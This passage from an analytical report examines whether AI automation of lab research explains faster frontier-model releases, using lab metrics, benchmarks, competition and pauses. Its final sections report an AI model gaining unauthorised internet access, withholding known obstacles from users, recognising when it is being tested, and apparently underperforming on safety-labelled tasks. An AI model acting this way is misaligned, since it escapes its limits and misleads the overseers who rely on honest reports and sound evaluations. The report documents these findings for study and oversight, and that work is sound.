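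He also describes a "paradigm tax". Current models learned about the transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and code files. A technique that AI invents next year will have no such literature, so AI may be worse at using its own inventions than human ones. Developers can generate explanations and examples, but that slows development.

Davidson argues that these delays slow the loop without stopping its acceleration, because they lengthen each step by about the same proportion. If successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and each now takes 1.5 times as long, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each is still shorter than the one before. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. The argument depends on the multiplier staying constant. If it grew by a third with each step, every step in this example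 would take 18 months.

His reply mostly concerns the period after AI matches human researchers. He accepts that before then, including during the releases of 2026, data shortages could cause significant delays, especially if skills learned in one RL environment transfer poorly to other tasks. Patel's objection is therefore stronger against a fast loop today than against one after that point.

### Steps that have to happen in order

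Steps that depend on each other have to be done in order, however much labour is added. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. Better tools may later shorten those rounds.

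The same limit applies to post-training. Suppose a two-month cycle includes 20 days that AI cannot shorten, such as long rollouts and the final safety tests. If AI makes the other 40 days of work ten times faster, the cycle falls to 24 days, a 2.5-fold speed-up. If that work took no time, the cycle would still last 20 days, a threefold speed-up.

Longer tasks could make the fixed part grow. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke discusses Patel's question of why progress has not slowed if harder tasks take models longer to attempt and need more computation. Part of the answer is that systems can overlap rollouts with training, so one long task does not hold up every update. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so developers could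 keep shortening them.

Only the developers know how much of their cycle is fixed. Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report how long one round of their loop takes, separately for pretraining and for RL.

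## Records from inside the labs: AI's part in building its successors

Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have reported how much of their development work AI does, including how much code it writes and how many hours AI agents run. They have not reported how long one round of their improvement loop takes. The companies produce these figures themselves, and more work does not always mean a model is finished sooner.

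### Code written by Claude

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code. The figure counts merged lines that the company can trace to Claude. The true share is probably higher, because the tracing has gaps and the lines not traced to Claude include automatically generated files. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrects a popular misreading of the figure, which is a share of code, not of engineers.

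The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It gave larger figures in an October securities filing. According to the news outlet Infobae, Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

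Line counts are a poor measure of people's work, as a rough calculation shows. If an engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times the engineer's 2024 total. By the autumn, with 45 times as much code and Claude writing 90%, the other 10% would be 4.5 times the 2024 total. Engineers who now mostly direct and review Claude's work are surely not typing several times as much as before, so most of the remainder is probably generated files or code by Claude that Anthropic failed to trace.

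Much of the new code may also be worth little. According to a guess in a blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. Other code is valuable but does not speed up releases. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened. No model release depended on those fixes, so they probably did not bring the next one closer.

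### The staff poll

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The question's wording should exclude extra work like the API fixes, so the poll is more relevant to cycle time than the line counts are. But people find it hard to estimate how long a task would have taken without help. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and cites METR's research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

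A fourfold gain in output would speed up model development by much less than fourfold, since researchers also need chips and time for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observes, or about 40-fold if staff are right that their output has quadrupled. Redwood's author thinks this is far too high and guesses that making researchers about five times faster would be enough.

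The two views imply different release intervals. Suppose the pace of overall progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output. If it takes a 40-fold gain in output to double the pace, a fourfold gain raises it by a factor of 1.3. If it takes only a fivefold gain, a fourfold gain raises it by a factor of 1.8. A developer that kept the improvement per release constant could then shorten a 104-day interval, Anthropic's average in 2025, to 80 days in the first case and 57 in the second. Anthropic's actual average in 2026 was 58 days, but each release also brought a smaller improvement.

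According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR, which had access to internal records, later attributed most of a roughly twofold speed-up to AI.

### Claude as researcher and as judge

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in a research project. The company took 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had followed a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

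The test favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that replaced the researcher at every step would therefore often make things worse. The comparison between models is more useful, and it suggests that newer ones could save researchers calendar time by helping them avoid some detours.

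Claude does better when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. On average, Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and says not to expect real training runs to speed up as much.

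In another experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between a poor baseline and the best possible result, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computation. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of production size, and a method that works only on small models cannot speed up development of the next flagship.

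Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the broadest figure. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate. If they gave Claude too much credit, the 26% is too high, but the increase is harder to explain as bias as long as Anthropic rated both months the same way. The post also covers how well people oversee the agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures.

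How much time Claude would save by leading a quarter of the work depends on which tasks it led. If those tasks ran in parallel with a long training run, the model would be ready on the same day as before. If they all lay on the critical path (the chain of steps that each have to wait for the one before) and Claude did them instantly, the cycle would shorten by about a quarter.

### Agent workdays at OpenAI

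OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the time its agents run with the time its researchers work. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total was lower than the humans'. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used agents only modestly at the start of the year but was using more than $600 of computation a day at API prices by August.

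To calculate the ratio, OpenAI adds up the running time of all agents, including those that other agents start, and divides it into eight-hour days. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts 3.1 agent-workdays into 24.8 hours of agent time per human day, spread over many agents at once. The figure measures how much researchers use agents, so a researcher who runs four agents all day adds four agent-workdays even if three of them fail. An agent that takes twice as long over the same task adds twice as much.

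OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' requests. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, so the agents may explain only part of the increase. Researchers now also post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and one support team has stopped holding office hours because so few people came. This is a smaller observation, but it relates more directly to cycle time, because someone who would once have waited a day for help with a broken experiment can now ask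 an agent and carry on.

OpenAI states that, by its own measurements, it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures. OpenAI does not say there that agents brought any particular release forward. In a November follow-up, it lists lines of code, experiments and its own version of the ECI as outputs, of which only the ECI measures how good the resulting models are.

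Both companies benefit when people believe these figures. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic published its June account while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. OpenAI repeated the 3.1 figure in *The work now within reach*, an essay about what customers can do with its models. METR (2026) notes that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes, which makes them hard to generalise. The companies have disclosed many of the weaknesses, so they are probably reporting the numbers honestly, but they chose which numbers to publish.

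### Independent experiments

The most relevant outside test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), measures how quickly a model reaches a research result with a fixed amount of hardware. It gave 20 models eight new AI research problems, such as choosing pretraining data or fine-tuning a model. The models could only design experiments and interpret the results. The same separate agent wrote the code and ran the experiments in every run, using a single Nvidia H100 GPU, so a model's own programming skill gave it no advantage. Each run ended after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

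The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent. The best human attempt at each problem became the baseline. For example, if the expert needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, experiments that take an expert 40 GPU-hours would take about 17. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

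Measured by the best result reached within the limits, the models' performance relative to the experts has doubled every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Newer models thus reach an expert's result much sooner, but their final results are improving at the same pace as before. If research inside the laboratories follows the same pattern, that would favour quicker releases over larger improvements.

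Some of the design probably overstates the models' ability. Most problems at a laboratory need far more than one GPU and have no scoring program that returns an answer within ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few for a firm result. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance, because they rarely repeated experiments. None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a new idea, meaning a component missing from the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions.

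MirrorCode tests programming over longer periods by having a model rebuild a program it can run but whose source code it cannot see. Import AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, at a cost of $251, to finish one task that the testers believe would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. Few programming jobs at a laboratory come with a finished program to compare against, but some do, such as rewriting training code to run faster and give the same results.

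### Which steps of a release can get shorter

The published evidence of time savings is strongest for the work before and around training.

| Step | Evidence that AI saves time | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and repairing code | Claude found the cause of crashing training jobs in two hours, a job of two to three days | People review the code |
| Experiments | A 2.3-fold saving in TasteVal | Chips, and problems with no quick score |
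| Pretraining and RL runs | Fewer delays from crashes; faster code | The run itself, especially with long rollouts |
| Evaluation and safety testing | Claude reviews code and can run tests | Tests of the final checkpoint, outside testers, decisions by people |

Anthropic has already run into one of these limits. As engineers merged more code, human review became a bottleneck, so Claude now reviews every proposed change first. Based on a retrospective test, these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

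Faster code can shorten a training run, but a developer may prefer to use the speedup to train a better model for the same number of days. Safety testing is also hard to shorten, and more capable models may need more of it, as GPT-6 Astra did. Agents can prepare the next version in the meantime, but retraining still takes time even if Claude writes all the code.

### Whether the dates fit

Release intervals started to shrink before AI did much of this work. GPT-4 Turbo came 237 days after GPT-4, GPT-4o came 189 days after that, and o1 followed 122 days later, in September 2024. Segreto's industry-wide average also fell between 2023 and 2024, though partly because of pooling. Code per engineer at Anthropic was flat in both years. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic found that its engineers and researchers used Claude most often to fix errors and learn about the codebase. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities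 progress has sped up* dates the faster growth in capabilities to April 2024, which is also too early for this work to explain it, since Claude Code came out ten months later.

Better choice of experiments cannot explain the early change either. In TasteVal, o1 had a compute multiplier of 0.07. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, still reached only 0.14 on four of the problems. At these multipliers, a laboratory that let the models choose its experiments would have wasted most of its compute.

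OpenAI's releases did not speed up as its use of agents grew. Its shortest interval, the 28 days between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, ended in December 2025, when the median researcher still used agents only modestly. The intervals before GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which came out in the months before agents' running time overtook people's working time, were 84 and 49 days. The intervals before GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out afterwards, were 77 and 56 days. Both pairs average 66.5 days. This is weak evidence against a loop, because Astra's extra safety tests lengthened the last interval and work that agents did in the summer may not reach users until 2027. The dates do show that OpenAI reached its current pace without heavy use of agents.

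Anthropic's release dates fit better. Its main releases were 104 to 133 days apart in 2023 and the first half of 2024, with no clear trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed after 249 days, in the same month as Claude Code. The next four intervals were 87, 75, 55 and 56 days, just as code per engineer began to climb. The company was also expanding in other ways at the time, so the timing does not establish a cause.

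Release speed stopped tracking code output in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's code per engineer rose from 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter to more than 45 times in the third, yet the next main releases, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, took 84 and 69 days. The two multiples may count code differently, but output clearly rose. The number of product lines also increased. Anthropic says its staff are both working faster and taking on a wider range of work. The release dates show more of the second effect, with AI helping the same people work on more versions at once.

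## Competition, finance and pauses: the commercial evidence

Commercial pressure can change the launch date of a nearly finished model or lead a developer to make more versions. Outsiders can see the first effect more easily, because memos leak and rivals' launch dates are public.

### The "code red" of December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and the model topped public leaderboards. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Sun (2025), relaying reports in The Verge and The Information, writes that Altman delayed work on advertising and AI agents to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The Verge's sources said OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 forward from later in December to 9 December. OpenAI launched it on 11 December.

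IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025) attributes the memo to slowing ChatGPT traffic and fear of losing customers to Google. It adds that some staff apparently wanted to postpone the release and develop the model further. But Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters on launch day that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red.

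Both accounts can be true. Ten days is too short to train, test and launch a flagship model, so GPT-5.2 must have been close to ready when Altman wrote the memo. The memo could still have changed the launch date. If OpenAI had originally planned to launch by 31 December, it brought the launch forward by at most 20 days, and the interval after GPT-5.1 would have been at most 48 days instead of 28. Even 48 days is about half of OpenAI's average interval for 2025.

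Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025). PaLM 2, Google's next main release in the release table, came 161 days after ChatGPT, while GPT-5.2 came 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. A developer can respond to a rival within 23 days only if it already has another version well advanced, so OpenAI's response is also evidence that work on its versions overlapped.

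### Four launches in three days

In August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out, Altman promised a shorter wait for GPT-6 than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6*. GPT-6 Astra came out 392 days after GPT-5, less than half the previous gap of 877 days.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on Tuesday 1 September 2026, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on Wednesday, and OpenAI released Astra on Thursday. Altman told CNBC that Thursday that all the companies were iterating faster, and that the recent burst of releases was partly because everyone had come back from the summer holidays (interview reported in Chinese by IT之家, *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显*, 2026).

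Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at Notre Dame's business school, told CNBC that the timing was no coincidence, since the developers are competing for the same customers' budgets. Noah Faro, who leads technology at the financial start-up Farsight, said one company could anticipate another's launch because they rent computing power from the same few suppliers and can see how much capacity is available, and because rumours travel fast in the industry.

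Some details of the week do look like a race. TMTPost's *模型发布当天就过时* reports that Meta's model overtook Google's on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index within about five hours. OpenAI presented Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the company as trying to regain the initiative. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed several of Astra's benchmark figures after publishing its launch post. The changes could be a sign of haste, but late test runs could also explain them.

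### Do launches cluster more than chance would allow?

OpenAI and Anthropic launched models on the same day twice in 2026. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. On 22 September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI also launched a model. If two developers each released six models a year on independent dates, they would share a launch day about once a decade (6 × 6 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.1 times a year).

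Six releases a year is too low if models such as GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 5.5 count. Between June and November, Anthropic launched a model of some kind every 22 days, which is nearly 17 a year. If OpenAI launched as often and neither company released anything at weekends, they would share about one launch day a year by chance, so two in one year would be unremarkable.

Main releases give a cleaner comparison. From 14 March 2023 to 17 November 2026, Anthropic had 16 and OpenAI had 14, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Four pairs came within three days of each other:

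- GPT-4 and the first Claude, on the same day in March 2023
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, in February 2025
- Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, in August 2025
- Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026

If the two companies had chosen their release dates independently, with the same number of releases each year, there would be about 1.4 such pairs on average. Four or more would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Excluding the 2023 pair leaves three, and three or more would occur by chance about one time in seven. The two companies may well time their launches around each other, but 30 releases are too few to prove it.

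The first week of September is harder to attribute to chance. That summer, Anthropic's whole range and Google's Flash line each had a launch about every three weeks, Meta had one about every four weeks, and OpenAI had a main release every eight. If their launch dates were independent, all four companies would launch within the same three days only once in twenty or thirty years. This estimate somewhat overstates how surprising the cluster was, because observers noticed it before anyone calculated its odds, and there are many possible groups of four among a dozen active developers.

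Even if releases did cluster, that would not prove that developers were racing each other. Releases could cluster because new chips reach developers at similar times, or because developers' conferences fix some launch dates months ahead. Altman's holiday explanation fits 2026, when the release table has no main release between 9 July and 1 September, but not 2025, when GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 all came out in August.

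The lull of August 2026 has another possible cause. On 19 August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each held models back, or were still doing so, after AI models broke into real computer systems. If several companies delayed models for the same reason, they would tend to release them at about the same time once the worry eased, even if none was watching the others.

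### Share listings and Anthropic's prospectus

In 2026, three large AI developers prepared to go public. SpaceX, whose models are called Grok, listed in June. Anthropic began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83 a share, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, according to Ingram (2026) in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*. Parekh (2026), a former Goldman Sachs analyst who writes a newsletter on AI, puts OpenAI's listing in 2027.

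A company that sells shares has to describe its business and risks in a prospectus, and it can face lawsuits if the description misleads investors, so a prospectus is better evidence of the company's thinking than an interview. Anthropic's became public on 26 October and includes about 94 pages of risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that Claude writes a growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. Anthropic also warns in the filing that if Claude misbehaved in that work, it could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models.

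Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as more explicit about competition. By his account, Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves its own successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. If he is right, the two explanations for the faster cadence overlap, because competition is Anthropic's reason for building the loop.

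Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about thirtyfold, from $376 million at the start of 2025 to $11.6 billion by mid-2026, according to Parekh. The company has committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, which is 12 years of sales at its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. It can afford this only if revenue keeps growing quickly, and it warns in the filing that it expects growth to slow.

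Frequent releases have not guaranteed that growth. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 but rose by only 45% in the third, although the company launched four models in each. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. He writes that many users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while GPT-6 Astra impressed people. Anthropic's handling of users' data in Fable and a seasonal dip in demand may also have contributed. Customers seem to have cared more about how good the models were than about how many Anthropic released.

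New shareholders in Anthropic have little formal power to demand more launches, though they can still put pressure on the company by selling their shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company controlled by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a separate trust can elect most of the board.

The release dates show no rush before the listing. Fable 5.2 came out ten days before trading began and 69 days after Fable 5.1, a longer gap than Anthropic's average for the year.

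### The "release inflation" critique

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. TMTPost's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*, a Chinese commentary published a week later, treats the launch as an example of "release inflation", in which launches become a routine performance target and each one means less to users.

The commentary argues that OpenAI's finances explain the date. OpenAI's revenue passed $10 billion in the third quarter, but its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Every request costs money to serve, so OpenAI needed to show investors that its costs were falling. It advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as 20% cheaper per token than GPT-6 Astra just as investors were deciding what Anthropic was worth.

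Users were divided about the model itself. It scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games and 78.3% on a test of long professional projects, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, but the developer Theo Browne called it OpenAI's worst launch. He had asked the model to rewrite a compiler, a program that translates code, to run faster. After seven days, it had mostly reduced the size of the code, and the compiler was 56% slower. He repeated the instruction, but the model made no progress on speed in the next four days.

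This explains well why users might feel let down, but it does not show that money determined the release date. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but stopped the release because of safety and alignment problems, then reworked the model for about a month and renamed it 6.2. That delay would have moved the release to November regardless of any rival's share sale. If its finances had left OpenAI no choice, it would also have been more likely to release the October version.

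The wider charge, that each launch now brings little, fits some developers better than others. OpenAI's average gain per main release did not shrink after GPT-5, as the capability scores showed, while Anthropic's fell by a quarter. The commentary's main example of assembly-line releases is Google's Gemini 4 family. It spreads the Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen models over three months, but Google's changelog puts Carbon, Hydrogen and a fourth model, Neon, within nine days in November, which is closer to one launch in several sizes than to monthly releases.

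Faro made a similar distinction about the September launches. He regarded most as point releases built on existing models and named only two recent models as having changed the industry, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July.

### How quickly customers move to new models

Customers who switch models quickly give developers a reason to release often. Vercel, which hosts websites and AI applications, found that models in use have a half-life of about six weeks and that most AI traffic runs on models less than two months old (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models*).

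Suppose the half-life means that a model's use halves every six weeks, and that each new release restores its developer's use to its peak. With a release every 104 days, Anthropic's average in 2025, use would fall to 18% of the peak before the next launch and average 48% over the interval. With a release every 58 days, Anthropic's average in 2026, use would fall only to 38% and average 64%. The faster schedule would bring in about a third more business from models of the same quality.

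This overstates the incentive, because many customers who leave a model move to the same company's next one. The direction of cause is also unclear. Users can switch to a newer model only once it has been released, so a short half-life may mainly reflect frequent releases. Vercel's customers are also professional software developers, who can probably change models more easily than a bank or a hospital can.

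PitchBook's analyst note on Anthropic's listing describes a market where customers are less ready to switch. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, while switching costs do not fade. Large companies have built Claude Code into their software pipelines and compliance procedures, so a rival's better model does not easily displace it. On this view, Anthropic could release less often and still keep at least its largest customers.

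Landymore (2026), in *Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore*, reported in August that customers' spending on Anthropic's flagship was levelling off because cheaper models did the work well enough. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came within 0.3 percentage points of Claude Opus 5 on a test of long software tasks, at less than a sixth of the price per output token. Price competition rewards frequent releases of cheap models, which add launches without advancing the frontier.

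Some buyers are tired of the pace of model releases. Zhen Lu, head of the cloud company Runpod, told CNBC that "model fatigue" had become a real problem and that companies feel obliged to keep attracting attention. Suresh Vasudevan, chief executive of Clockwork Systems, said that testing new models uses so much computing power that his company might test only five of the ten it wanted to evaluate for a task. But he also said that even incremental releases had become so strong that people could hardly tell which were real leaps.

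Researchers are further behind. Across the 40 AI studies in Iacono's audit, the newest model tested was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. For journal articles, the median was 395 days. At Vercel's half-life, a model would lose about 99% of its use in 281 days.

If customers cannot test every model, they may choose the brand they know. That would weaken the incentive to release often, but no developer has publicly said it slowed down for this reason.

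### What happened when work stopped

Pauses show how closely releases depend on current training. If a developer releases each model as soon as it is ready and has nothing else in progress, a two-week stop in training should delay the next release by about two weeks. A developer with finished or nearly finished unreleased models can keep releasing during the stop.

| Interruption | What stopped | Launches in the meantime | Next main release |
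|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Access to Claude Fable 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Fable 5.1, 84 days after Fable 5 |
| OpenAI, two weeks from 18 August 2026 | Some RL | No main release | GPT-6 Astra, 56 days after GPT-5.6 |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Probably GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra |

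Anthropic's case is the least informative, because the suspension affected users' access but not necessarily training. Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June, the day before Fable 5 returned, so work on other product lines continued. The 84-day interval before Fable 5.1 was 26 days longer than Anthropic's average for the year. The suspension may have caused some of the difference, but one long interval could have many causes.

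Axios reported OpenAI's first pause on 18 August. OpenAI released Astra 16 days later. The gap between GPT-5.6 and Astra was shorter than the company's average gap between releases in 2026, so Astra had probably already passed the stage the pause affected. Siegler mentions less flattering explanations for the August slowdown, including a shortage of computing power and a wish to cut spending before going public. Either would make the pause partly commercial.

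OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the September pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol appear to have come out during the twelve-day pause, though their dates are less certain than those of the pause. If the dates are right, OpenAI released two successive versions of Sol within twelve days, about as long as DeepSeek needed for all of R1's RL training. OpenAI could hardly have planned, trained and tested the second version after launching the first, so either their development overlapped or both were ready before the first launched.

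However, these were not OpenAI's strongest models. The pause covered only the most capable ones, so work on Sol and Luna may never have stopped. The launches show that OpenAI had several versions close to release, but not that it could have kept releasing models through a complete halt.

The next Astra is a stricter test because it was in the range the pause covered. Despite the pause and the cancelled October version, it took 75 days, which is within the 49 to 84 days between OpenAI's releases earlier in 2026. Without those setbacks, a mid-October release would have come after about six weeks. OpenAI therefore lost roughly a month, but the release table hardly shows the delay because the company had been well ahead of its usual schedule.

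### Time for safety testing

Developers publish the results of their safety tests but rarely say how many days testers had, so outsiders cannot check whether testing has become shorter as releases have become more frequent. The code red at OpenAI is a reason for concern because the company reportedly moved GPT-5.2 forward while some staff wanted to keep working on it, though the reports are about development in general and do not mention shortened safety tests.

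In most of the documented cases from 2026, however, developers slowed or restricted releases. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners for 13 days, slowed GPT-6 Astra to add tests, and held the following version back for about a month. It first offered Astra only to businesses, so that they could repair weaknesses the model might help attackers exploit. After the September pause, it began to require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release.

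These cases are a biased sample, because a company gains a reputation for caution by announcing a delay for safety but has no reason to announce that it cut a test from four weeks to two. OpenAI said Astra's rollout was as careful and as fast as possible, but outsiders cannot tell from that how it chose between care and speed.

Extra time does not always lead to a better model. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and the company brought in outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI released the model and disclosed that in its own tests, when the model met a known obstacle during a long task, it failed to tell the user 22% of the time, compared with 11% for its predecessor.

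The outside evaluators found a problem that more days of testing might not solve, because a model that behaves differently when tested can pass a long evaluation as easily as a short one. In 41% of Apollo's samples at high reasoning effort, the model showed signs of knowing that it was being tested. METR gave the model tasks labelled as either safety research or capability research, and it completed nearly 40% fewer of the hidden scoring items under the safety label.
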